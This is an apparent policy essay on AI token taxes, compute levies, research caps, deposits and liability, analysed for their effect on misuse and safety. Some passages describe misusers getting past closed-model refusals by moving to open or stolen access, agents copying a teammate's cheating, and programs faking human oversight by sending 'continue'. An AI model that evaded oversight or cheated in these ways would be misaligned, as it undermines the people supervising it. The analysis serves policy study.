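H.R. 10044 defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Taken literally, that could describe a pixel or a line in a bank statement, so the Treasury would have to narrow the definition. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government. He said people can divide and rearrange digital data in endless ways.

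This objection is strong against a fixed levy but weak against a percentage levy. Developers already bill customers a price, and 10% of that price is the same however many tokens the text contains. Casar's token calculation also uses market value, so fitting more text into each token wouldn't lower the result. The 3% calculation would apply to a company that stopped selling tokens and charged for finished tasks instead.

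A disadvantage of a percentage levy, as described earlier, is that it shrinks in money terms as prices fall. Irwin and colleagues overlook this when they compare their tax with one on computing operations. They argue that if a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, a tax on computing would fall by half while a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed levy, but their own percentage levy would also fall by half if the developer passed the savings on to customers.

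### The objection to taxing an input

Many economists oppose taxes on the inputs businesses use in production. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, bases this objection on a well-known result by James Mirrlees and Peter Diamond, which implies that governments should tax the output instead.

Suppose a firm can produce an advertisement with $100 worth of tokens or $105 worth of staff time. Without a tax, it chooses the tokens. A 10% levy raises their cost to $110, so the firm uses its staff instead. The advertisement now takes $5 more in resources to make, and the government collects nothing. Albrecht adds that a tax on computing would also raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and everything else that depends on computing.

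Albrecht mainly argues against a tax on computing hardware, but the argument applies equally to a token tax that businesses pay. Albrecht says a token tax that exempts businesses is just a sales tax on AI services. Korinek and Lockwood would probably agree, since they defend it as a tax on consumption.

Albrecht also doubts that such taxes would raise much money. AI is a small part of the economy, so a tax on it would need a high rate to pay for large social programmes. The economic waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a tax ten times as high wastes about a hundred times as much.

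Casar replied in the New York Times interview that revenue from a tax on AI will grow as AI replaces workers, while corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. The finances of leading developers give him some support, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already does not work for large multinational companies, so governments need something new in any case.

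These arguments don't settle whether a government should tax AI to reduce harm, because the advertisement example assumes that the tokens harm nobody. If producing the advertisement with an agent caused $20 of damage to strangers, the full cost would be $120, and the firm would be right to use its staff for $105. A corrective levy would have to include businesses, because an agent can delete a stranger's files whether a business or an individual owns it. Exempting businesses therefore makes a token tax a poor safety measure, even though it makes the tax efficient for raising revenue.

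Albrecht thinks this kind of argument might instead justify a subsidy, since people learn from one another's use of computing and build new inventions on top of it. But Albrecht is wary of arguments about external effects in general, because people can use them to justify almost anything.

### How the rates compare with risky use

This table applies the elasticities from the invented market to the proposed rates. It assumes tokens cost $1 per million, sellers pass on the whole levy, and nobody can avoid it. The second column uses the earlier example of an agent step that costs 8 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra.

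| Levy | Added to an 8-cent agent step | Harmless use (elasticity 1.1) | Deliberate misuse (0.1) | Careless use (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Casar's revenue rate, Amodei) | 0.24 cents | −3% | −0.3% | −6% |
| 10% (Weinberg) | 0.8 cents | −10% | −1% | −17% |
| $0.50 per million (Cuban's upper limit) | 5 cents | −36% | −4% | −56% |

A 3% levy would come to 3 cents per million tokens. The best single rate in that market was about 85 cents against deliberate misusers and $2.77 against careless users, or 28 and 92 times the 3% levy. A percentage levy would have to reach about 41% to halve careless use and exceed 100,000% to halve deliberate misuse.

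In the break-even examples, only Cuban's levy, if set above 25 cents per million tokens, would remove the profit from both the careless overnight run and the mass fraud campaign. None of the proposals would come near the $15 needed to stop the targeted fraud. Weinberg's 10% tax would have erased the profit from the smart-contract scan by Xiao and colleagues, but not if the attacker had first ruled out half the contracts.

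Cuban's levy looks like the best of these for safety, even though its purpose is to save energy. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, it would add about 6% to the cost of uncached input and 1% to the cost of output, but 125% to the cost of cached input, which unattended agents use in huge quantities. However, its exemption for open-source models would give people misusing AI an obvious way to avoid it.

The low rates make sense for raising money. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduced AI use would shrink its own revenue. They would rather tax capital income in general.

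Even a low rate could pay for a lot of oversight, but H.R. 10044 reserves its revenue for the jobs programme and related training, so none of it would go to monitoring dangerous uses.

### What governments have enacted

As of early December 2026, no country or US state appears to have enacted a tax on tokens. H.R. 10044 has not had a vote. Even if it passed, the tax would apply only to transactions made at least a year later, and the Treasury could suspend it in a national emergency.

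Lawmakers have gone further with taxes on data centres. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's legislature approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Leddy reports that Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a federal version that would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and electricity makes up a tenth of its inference costs, the federal tax would raise those costs by only about 1%.

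Some groups want to ban taxes that target AI. ALEC, an organisation that drafts model bills for state legislatures, has written *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, which would forbid states from singling out AI for taxation, including by taxing computing power.

Other countries may worry about how the United States would react. Irwin and colleagues point out that it threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed the revenue of American digital companies. They suggest that countries introduce a token tax as a group, which would be harder to resist. They would also consider waiting until AI companies' profits or economic growth reached transformative levels, to avoid discouraging innovation. Waiting might suit a tax meant to replace lost wages, but a safety levy that started so late would not cover the early years of cheap agents.

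Many governments already tax AI less noticeably, through value-added tax (VAT). About 170 countries have a VAT, and in many of them consumers pay it on AI subscriptions. Britain's standard rate is 20%, twice Weinberg's surcharge. Businesses can usually reclaim VAT on what they buy, so it works much like the consumer tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

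## Ways around a levy

A token levy is charged on sales, so people can avoid it by buying from a seller it doesn't cover or by not buying at all. They can switch to an open-weight model, run one on their own computer, buy from abroad or use somebody else's account. Developers can also use their own models without buying anything. These routes differ greatly in cost, and a route that works for a criminal may not work for a hospital.

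### Open-weight models on commercial hosts

If a levy covers only closed models, the easiest way to avoid it is to pay a commercial host to run an open-weight model. The customer needs no hardware of their own, and on a marketplace such as OpenRouter they may only have to change the model name in their code.

Customers already had a strong reason to switch to open models in 2025, when these cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only from about 25% in January to 45% in August, according to Demirer and colleagues. By December it had fallen back to 25%, after closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular.

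In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue in the same marketplace, though they cost six times as much as open models on average. Closed models scored only about 10% better on benchmarks, and open models typically caught up within three to six months. In the summer of 2025, customers used GPT-4.1 far more than the open model Qwen 235B, which beat it on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price.

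If every customer who could have switched to an open model that was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks had done so, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons customers didn't switch. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in practice, such as reliability. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts to one model, or may want a large supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. Some customers don't know about the alternatives, or wrongly believe that an open model will expose their data. The study can't separate these reasons, so it doesn't show that the customers were making a mistake.

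A small levy on closed models would probably have moved few of their customers to open ones. Suppose a closed model costs $6 per million tokens and an open one costs $1. Switching saves $5, so customers who have considered switching and stayed must think the closed model is worth at least $5 more to them. A 10% levy on the closed model raises the saving to $5.60, which moves only the customers who value the difference at between $5 and $5.60, plus perhaps a few who had never compared prices until they saw news of the levy.

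By the middle of 2026, open models accounted for 69% of OpenRouter's tokens, and NeuronFeed, citing a report by Mozilla, reported that the seven most used models there were all open. Price alone can't explain the increase, because the discount was already huge when the open share was 25%. Improvements in open models are a more likely cause. NeuronFeed reports that the open model Kimi K3 scored 57 on a widely used index of AI capability, 4 points below the best closed model at the time, Claude Opus 5. Closed developers have since released stronger models.

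As open models improved, some became more expensive. In July 2026 the median leading open model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest still cost about 90% less. A small levy matters more when prices are close. If a closed model costs $1 and an open one 85 cents, a 10% levy on the closed model increases the saving by two thirds, from 15 cents to 25 cents. In the example with prices of $6 and $1, the same levy increases the saving by only 12%.

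Many of the customers most ready to switch probably run agents. Chris Clark of OpenRouter says Chinese models, many of which are open, are especially common in the agent workflows of US companies. But OpenRouter handled only about 1% of paid inference in 2025, by Nagle and Yue's estimate, and customers elsewhere may be much slower to switch.

### The user's own hardware

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. Whether running the model themselves is worthwhile depends mainly on how much they use the computer.

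Suppose a suitable computer costs $3,000, lasts three years, draws half a kilowatt and writes 50 tokens a second, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. These numbers are invented, but they show how the cost varies:

| Situation | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|
| Buys the computer and uses it two hours a day | $8.03 |
| Buys the computer and runs it nonstop | $1.05 |
| Already owns the computer and pays only for electricity | $0.42 |

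A commercial host can process many customers' requests on the same chips at once, which makes each token much cheaper. Qwen 235B cost about 18 cents per million tokens in the summer of 2025. A 10% levy would have added less than 2 cents, too little to make anyone buy a computer to avoid it. A fixed levy of 50 cents per million tokens would have raised the price to 68 cents, enough to make people who own a powerful gaming computer consider using that instead.

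People who avoid a levy by running a model on their own computer would have to accept a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest open models need far more memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, over 40 times the memory of such a card.

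For some misuse, an older or smaller model is good enough. A person making sexual images of someone they know can use an image model that runs on a home computer. An attacker trying to break into a well-defended company probably wants a much better model, but may be able to rent the hardware to run one.

A firm can also avoid a levy on tokens by renting servers by the hour and running a downloaded model on them, because it then buys computing time instead of tokens. If it spends $5 million a year on tokens from an open model's host, a 10% levy costs it $500,000, which might pay for two or three engineers to run the model instead. A firm that spends $5,000 would save only $500. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argues that a flat token tax would favour large firms because they can host their own models and negotiate discounts.

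Faivre and Cen are less worried. They say that if the tax is low enough, companies that merely use AI as a tool are unlikely to develop their own, because building a model from scratch is expensive. That is true, but a company can also avoid the tax by using a model that someone else has published.

### Hosts in other countries

Critics of AI taxes often warn that the industry will move abroad. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, predicts this for a tax on computing power, and Leddy quotes a similar prediction from the Tax Foundation about proposals to end tax breaks for US data centres. Neither prediction is about a tax on tokens.

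The warning applies best to taxes based on where a model runs. If the United States taxes data centres, a provider can avoid the tax by serving customers in Texas from Norway. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax based on where the customer is, which a provider cannot avoid by moving.

Customers can still look for a foreign seller that ignores the tax. Faivre and Cen note that many governments already require sellers of digital services to collect tax at checkout. A large foreign company will usually comply to keep its customers, but an obscure host that takes cryptocurrency may not. Customers of such a host give up legal protection and may have to trust a stranger with their data. However, the extra distance delays each answer by only a fraction of a second, which hardly matters for an agent running overnight.

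Such a host would attract criminals and some hobbyists. A bank is unlikely to send it customer records to save 10%, and under many countries' VAT rules, a business that buys services from abroad has to report the tax itself anyway. Tax authorities could reach more of the small hosts through marketplaces such as OpenRouter. If OpenRouter had to add the levy to every sale, it would collect the levy for foreign hosts too, and only customers who bought directly from those hosts would avoid it.

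Foreign hosts can't offer Claude or GPT without a licence, so users who take this route would mostly get open models. A reseller could still open an account in a country without the levy and sell access to customers in a country that has one. If it charged the same 5.5% fee as OpenRouter, it could undercut a price that included a 10% levy by about 4%, and one that included a 50% levy by about 30%. A large black market would be much more likely with the 50% levy.

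### Stolen and resold accounts

People who use stolen accounts pay neither for the tokens nor the levy. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves using stolen cloud credentials to get access to Claude models, apparently to resell it. Sysdig estimated that a victim who didn't notice could be charged more than $46,000 a day. A 10% levy could have added more than $4,600 a day to the victim's bill.

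Microsoft sued a group that, according to the company, collected customers' login details that had been exposed online, altered Microsoft's AI service, and resold access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. The stolen accounts gave access to people who were deliberately misusing AI.

A levy might even slightly encourage the theft of access. Buyers of stolen access compare its price with what they would pay legally, so a 10% levy lets the thief charge up to 10% more. But an account's value may come from its verified status rather than its tokens. In the hacking tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more challenges once OpenAI had verified the testers' account. If stolen accounts keep that status, an attacker would have good reason to pay much more for a verified one.

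Spending caps limit losses from stolen accounts more directly than a levy does. A thief who takes over an account with Uber's $1,500 monthly limit can use at most $1,500 worth of tokens before the account stops working, whatever the tax rate.

Flat-rate plans are another source of cheap access. A reseller who got as many tokens from $1,200 of subscriptions as the mathematics project in *Beyond the Library* did, and sold them at half the metered price, would take in about $6,800. A 10% levy on the subscriptions would hardly reduce the profit. Providers have their own reason to stop this resale, because they would be supplying the tokens at a heavy discount.

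### Developers' internal use

A tax on sales doesn't apply when a developer runs its own model for research. This matters most for automated AI research, because the companies with the best models can do it without buying access to anyone else's.

Exempting internal use also gives leading developers an advantage over outside researchers. Suppose a start-up and a leading developer each use $100 million worth of tokens a year to automate AI research. Under a 10% levy, the start-up owes $10 million, while the developer owes nothing because its use is internal. If the developer buys the start-up, the start-up's use also becomes internal and is no longer taxed. A levy meant to slow automated research could therefore concentrate it in the companies that are furthest ahead, where outsiders can see less of it.

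H.R. 10044 tries to address part of this by taxing the market value of the tokens a company processes, according to PRIA's summary. But an unreleased model has no market price, and its developer would argue for valuing the tokens at cost, which could be far less than they would sell for.

Suppose a million tokens cost the developer $2 to produce, and it sells tokens from a similar model for $8. A 10% levy on the $8 price would be 80 cents, raising the developer's own cost by 40%, while a 10% levy on the $2 cost would raise it by only 10%. If the developer's elasticity is 0.5, it would use about 15% less inference if the tax office valued the tokens at $8, and about 5% less if it valued them at $2. If inference made up half the research budget, research effort would fall by roughly 8% or 2%, respectively, in the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

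The government would also have to decide which internal tokens count. Developers now train models partly by having them write millions of answers and rewarding the good ones. If the levy covered research but not training, developers would have a reason to label research as training.

### How a levy could increase harm

A levy that covers only closed models could make misuse more dangerous by pushing it to models that people can download and run themselves. Developers of closed models can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic traced a set of largely automated cyberattacks in 2025 because the attackers were using its model. If they had run a downloaded model on rented servers, no developer would have had a record of their requests.

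Consider 100 attempts at misuse on a closed model whose safeguards block 80 of them, so that 20 cause harm. A levy leads misusers to give up 10 of the 100 attempts on that model. They abandon four of these altogether and make the other six on an open model, which blocks nothing but is slightly less capable, so 90% of attempts succeed. The total number of harmful attempts is now

90 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.9 = 23.4

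The levy has reduced the number of attempts from 100 to 96 but increased the harm by 17%. In general, if s is the share of the departing attempts that reappear on an open model, harm increases when

s × (success rate on the open model) > (success rate on the closed model)

With these numbers, harm increases if more than 22% of the departing attempts move to an open model. In the invented example at the start, 40% of the tokens that risky users gave up reappeared at an untaxed host, which would be well above that threshold.

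The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they blocked only 10% of attempts, the success rate would be 90% on both models, and harm could not rise even if everyone moved. In the hacking tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9% with an unverified account. At those rates, harm would rise if just over a tenth of the departing attempts moved.

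Repeated refusals give an attacker a much stronger reason to switch to an open model than a 10% levy does. Most attackers who face refusals have presumably switched already, and those who remain on closed models have either found a way past the safeguards or need the extra capability. A small levy would therefore cause little further switching. The perverse effect of pushing misuse onto open models is most likely with a large levy, or among people who are only mildly interested in causing harm and use whichever model is cheapest.

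Ordinary customers have better reasons than misusers to stay with closed models. Some of the advantages Nagle and Yue list, such as safety and a legally responsible supplier, matter to a hospital but are useless or even a drawback to a criminal. The average customer's loyalty to closed models is therefore weak evidence of what misusers would do.

Switching models could make careless users' AI use more or less risky. Even the two closed models that Vaid compared differed greatly in how readily they copied a teammate's cheating. A firm that switches models to save 10% on tokens may change how its agents behave far more than how many tokens they use.

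### What different taxes would cover

The simplest remedy is to tax every host, including those that sell open models. Users would then have no tax reason to move from a closed model to an open one on a commercial host. The tax might not hurt existing users of open models much if they can switch to closed ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that if open models had been unavailable in 2025, their users could have moved to closed models of equal or better quality at an extra cost of 1% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue. Many closed developers sell small, cheap models that few people think of as alternatives to open ones.

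A tax on companies that deploy open models would fall on the user instead of the host, so it could cover a hospital that runs a model on its own servers. But tax inspectors would have to find out which companies run their own models. The version in H.R. 10044, which applies only to companies cutting workforce costs, would not cover most misuse.

Faivre and Cen also consider taxing data-centre computing. A sales tax would cover a firm that rents servers to run a downloaded model. It would miss a developer with its own data centre, so they suggest taxing all use of a data centre, including the owner's. The tax would have to be a fixed charge per unit of computing, because internal use has no sale price. It would avoid arguments about the market value of an unreleased model and would also cover training.

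Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to tax US data-centre operators' receipts shows how exemptions can reopen ways around a levy. According to the Tax Foundation, it would exempt corporate IT departments and "small" data centres. A company could use either to run an open model. The proposal would also set a minimum tax for large data-centre users, which some developers could have to pay.

Governments could instead tax the chips. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which data-centre operators or chip traders would pay. A chip tax applies equally to open and closed models, and to sales and internal use. But a company pays the same tax on a chip however much it uses it, so the tax has the same weakness as a flat-rate plan and would work only by making companies buy fewer chips. If chips make up half the cost of inference, a 10% chip tax would eventually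 raise that cost by about 5%.

This table compares the remedies. None of them would make a thief pay for a stolen account.

| Remedy | Open model on a domestic host | User's own hardware | Foreign host | Developer's internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on all hosts | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the host complies | Not covered |
| Tax on companies that deploy open models | Companies only | Companies only | Companies only | Not covered for closed models |
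| Charge on all data-centre computing | Covered | Covered only in data centres | Not covered | Covered |
| Tax on chips | New chips only | New chips only | Not covered | New chips only |
| Levy on the value of internal use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A levy on all hosts combined with a charge on developers' own data centres would cover most business use and much automated AI research. Careless users would usually pay, because few would set up a server or find an illegal host to save a few dollars. Deliberate misusers could still avoid paying by using a home computer, a foreign host or a stolen account.

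Irwin and colleagues want researchers to address the problem of people hosting their own models. They propose research on an international register of advanced AI chips and on hardware that can securely report how its owner is using it. A register of advanced chips would probably leave out ordinary gaming cards. Including them would mean tracking millions of home computers, most of which people use for games.

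## Taxes and limits aimed at specific dangerous uses

A token levy would charge the same for dangerous use as for harmless use, even if nobody could avoid it. A government could instead charge more for riskier use, or limit it outright. Either approach needs a sign of danger that a regulator or provider can observe and users can't easily fake.

### Calero's layered plan

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) describes a set of such tools. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but thinks a flat token tax would be a poor way to achieve one, because dangers such as losing control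 of an AI come mostly from more capable models, not from wider use of existing ones. The plan therefore mainly restricts the computing power that developers use for internal research.

| Measure | Purpose | What the government would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cap on each company's research computing | Prevent dangers that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control | All calculations used for research, including failed experiments |
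| Progressive tax on research computing just below the cap | Give society more time to adapt | The same total, with small users exempt |
| Cap on any single training run | Stop a company from putting its whole research allowance into one huge model | Calculations in that run |
| Tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability | Slow down job losses | Some index of capability |

The research cap matters most because, by one estimate for a single company, final training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research computing. A levy on sales would miss both the final runs and the rest of that research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds from one leading developer's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers.

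Auditors could estimate research computing by subtracting what a company uses to serve customers from its total. The company could cheat by labelling research as serving customers. Calero expects a large training run to be harder to disguise this way, so the plan caps those runs separately. A company could also split itself in two to get two allowances, so the government would have to add up the computing of related firms. A cap on each company would hold back only the leaders, and rivals could catch up. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing they can manage faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety.

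The deployment tax is meant to protect jobs, but a similar tax could improve safety. It would make strong models more expensive relative to weaker ones, which a uniform fixed levy would not. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens on GPT-5.5 alone would have raised its price from about 20 to 27 times that of GPT-5-nano. Calero acknowledges that capability is hard to measure and that too high a tax would push companies towards open-weight models.

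### Prices or quantities

If a government knew exactly how users would respond, it could reach the same level of use with a tax or with a cap. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the government doesn't know. A tax fixes the extra cost of each unit but leaves the amount of use uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

Applied to AI use, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

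σ² × (v − h) / (2v²)

Here v is how fast the value of an extra unit to users falls as they use more, and h is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. The variance σ² measures how far off the government's estimate of the value to users is likely to be. The tax is better if v is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger.

In an invented example, the government wants people to use 100 units, and each further unit is worth $1 less to users than the one before. Users turn out to value every unit $10 more than the government expected. Under a tax they use 110 units, while under a cap they stay at 100. If every unit does the same harm, the tax is better by $50, because the ten extra units are worth that much more to users than the harm they do. If each further unit does $5 more harm than the one before, the cap is better by $200.

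A steep rise in harm therefore favours a cap. Weitzman gives the example of a river that is fit for swimming until pollution passes a certain level. A strong response to price also favours a cap, because a small error in the tax rate then causes a large error in use. If each further unit in the example were worth only 50 cents less than the one before, users would exceed the target by 20 units instead of 10.

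When there are many independent users, a tax has an advantage because those who value the activity least will cut back the most. But if the activity tends to become more valuable to users as it becomes more harmful, a cap has an advantage, because under a tax they would do more of it just when it is most harmful. The choice between the two would matter little if the government could keep correcting the tax rate and users responded immediately, but AI changes far faster than tax laws.

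### Which suits each kind of risky use?

Careless unattended runs are the best candidates for a tax. They involve very many independent users, and if each run has a small chance of an accident, the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs. Agents that influence one another are an exception. If harmful behaviour becomes established above a certain group size, as word choices did in the experiments by Flint and colleagues, a limit on the number of connected agents would be safer than a tax.

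Weitzman's comparison needs an adjustment for deliberate misuse because it counts the value users lose as a loss to society, and few people would count a thief's lost income that way. If misusers' losses are excluded, the best amount of fraud is zero, and even one success is too many for an attack that could kill thousands of people. A provider that could identify misuse well enough to charge a special rate for it could refuse the request instead.

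The case for a cap is strongest for automated AI research. Only a few companies do it at the frontier, nobody knows how they would respond to a tax, and the danger might rise sharply once AI can improve itself without people. A better model could make research both more valuable and more dangerous, and Calero acknowledges that the companies willing to pay the most may be the ones creating the greatest risk. But nobody knows where the danger would rise sharply, or whether it would, and a badly chosen cap could ruin companies or have no effect.

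The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) also relies on limits. It suggests, as an example, that developers use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors working inside each company would check these shares. The company would have to publish its safety research. Its rivals could then use the results, so it would gain little from passing off other research as safety research. It could still cheat by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the proposal would also ban buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data.

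Another option in the same proposal is to let developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious option is to limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance per month that a company causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses Weitzman's approach to compare such rules. Fixed shares of computing make the dates of new models predictable but leave the danger uncertain, while a limit on risk does the reverse. However, enforcing a limit on risk requires measuring the risk, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it.

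The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes imposing limits only after automated research crosses a threshold set in advance. Companies would then have incentives to move staff and computing into safety work or serving customers. This approach would avoid restricting companies until there was evidence of serious danger, but it would depend on noticing the danger in time.

### Does expensive computing make developers safer?

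Competing developers have a reason to take too much risk, because each gains from being first but bears only part of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this by modeling the period from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, but they take 69 months under a common limit on their research. Restraint by only one developer achieves much less.

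Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether more expensive computing would make such a race safer. In their model, each developer divides the computing power it buys between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

Here p is the developer's performance and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing it uses for performance and for safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents β and α measure how strongly performance and safety, respectively, respond to computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

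If the developers are identical and pay the same price, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

A higher price leads developers to buy less computing both for safety work and for making systems more capable. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems are easier to make safe. The second effect is larger when the condition holds.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so a price rise improves the odds of avoiding a disaster only if θ is above 1. A developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, and a price rise leads it to halve both kinds of computing. If θ is 2, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

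Nobody has measured θ for the systems that matter, so we can't tell from the model whether a tax would help. Jensen and colleagues found the condition by solving the model for many combinations of values, which is weaker than a proof. Their model also leaves out time. A tax that slowed the race could give governments longer to prepare even if developers spent less on safety.

Exempting a developer's own computers from a tax would work like a subsidy to the leading companies. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can concentrate on safety. But a small advantage may make the race more dangerous, as developers who are behind neglect safety to catch up.

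Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be better. If passing exempted a developer from a 10% tax, one that spends $5 billion a year on computing would save $500 million a year. That saving would also give it a strong incentive to mislead the auditor.

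### Higher rates for unattended runs

A levy could start only after an agent has worked on its own for some time. In the earlier example of a 100-turn run, the agent processes 2.55 million input tokens in the first 50 turns and 7.55 million in the last 50. A levy of 50 cents per million input tokens after turn 50 would add $3.78 to a bill of $1.19. The user could avoid it by splitting the work into two runs of 50 turns.

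The provider would have to know when a person last checked the work. Anthropic can estimate this in Claude Code, but a provider that sells through an API may see only requests from the customer's program. That program could send "continue" every 20 turns to imitate a person. A real person could also approve each step without reading it.

Charging for dangerous actions might be better than a levy on the whole bill. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run with 1,000 tool calls would include eight such actions. Charging $1 for each would add $8 to an $80 bill, the same as a 10% levy, but users could reduce the charge by having the agent archive files instead of deleting them. They could also disguise a deletion by giving the tool a harmless name, since the provider may not see what the tool does on the customer's computer.

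A simpler rule would require the agent to get a person's approval before any irreversible action. The provider would need the same information as for the charge, but the rule would do more to prevent accidents, because a user who pays $1 can still delete the wrong file. But an overnight run might sit idle until morning, and Slesinsky's minimum reaction time has a similar drawback. A charge would let users pay to continue if their overnight work is valuable enough.

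### Refundable deposits

A deposit costs careful users less than careless ones, while a levy costs both the same. Suppose a provider requires a $1,000 deposit for long unattended runs and keeps it if an agent causes an accident. If careless users have a 5% chance of losing the deposit and careful users a 1% chance, being careful saves $40 on average.

Bornstein and Bedi suggest deposits for AI companies, modelled on bottle deposits. A company would get its deposit back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. People in Michigan were returning 95% of bottles within a year of the state introducing bottle deposits.

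But a returned bottle is easy to recognise, while a provider would have to discover an accident and trace it to the right account. Users would have a reason to hide accidents, and developers a reason not to report problems that others could learn from. A criminal using a stolen account would risk only the owner's deposit.

The deposit is also the most that anyone can lose, and developers could hardly set aside enough to cover the damage from a $100 billion disaster. For ordinary users, suspending accounts after an accident would be simpler, though people could open new ones unless the provider verified their identity.

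### Tradable permits

Under a permit system, the government limits the total and lets companies trade their shares. Bornstein and Bedi propose permits for the computing that companies use to serve customers, mainly to save energy. In their model, a company without permits does x computations, where

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Here a is the cost of a computation and k describes how quickly more computing improves performance. With permits, a becomes a + b, where b is the permit price per computation. This applies even if the company received its permits for free, because it could have sold the ones it uses. A permit therefore discourages computing in the same way as a tax of b per computation. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computation it covers, the company uses 29% less computing.

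The proposal would weaken its own limit by giving more free permits to companies that do more computing. This would restrict the energy used per computation more than the total amount of computing. The proposal also excludes AI development, out of concern that limiting it would harm research.

Letting companies trade permits is a drawback if some computing is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose the leading developer and a company that runs simple chatbots have 100 permits each, and the developer buys 80 from the chatbot company. The total is unchanged, but the developer can now do 80% more research. Calero rejects tradable permits for this reason. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* argues more generally that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated activities are not perfect substitutes.

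To enforce permits, a regulator would have to measure each company's computing across all its data centres. Companies could hide some of it abroad or label it as an exempt use. A fixed cap for each large developer would be simpler because it wouldn't need a permit market, but it would require the same measurements.

### Liability

Legal liability makes people pay for damage they cause, so the expected damages become part of the cost of an action. Suppose an overnight run uses $5 worth of tokens and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage to other people. The expected damages are $100, or 20 times the token bill. If a second agent could halve the risk by reviewing the work with $1 worth of tokens, the review would save the user $50 in expected damages.

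Liability also doesn't require the government to estimate the danger of each use in advance, because a court can wait to see what happened. Faivre and Cen point out that it is hard to forecast which capabilities attackers will exploit, or who the attackers will be.

But the victim has to find out who caused the damage and prove it. If only a quarter of victims succeed, the user's expected cost in the example falls from $100 to $25. If the user also has only $50,000 to pay with, it falls to $1.25. The review would then save the user about 63 cents, which is less than the review costs. A provider can help victims by keeping logs of what agents did, but a user can avoid those logs by running a downloaded model.

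Courts could hold the developer liable instead, since it usually has more money and can build in safeguards. Insurance would also help ensure that victims are paid, and insurers could charge careful users less. Bornstein and Bedi also describe a proposal by Dean Ball to protect developers from lawsuits over misuse if they meet safety standards certified by private bodies under government oversight. This would reward developers for meeting the standards but reduce their reason to exceed them.

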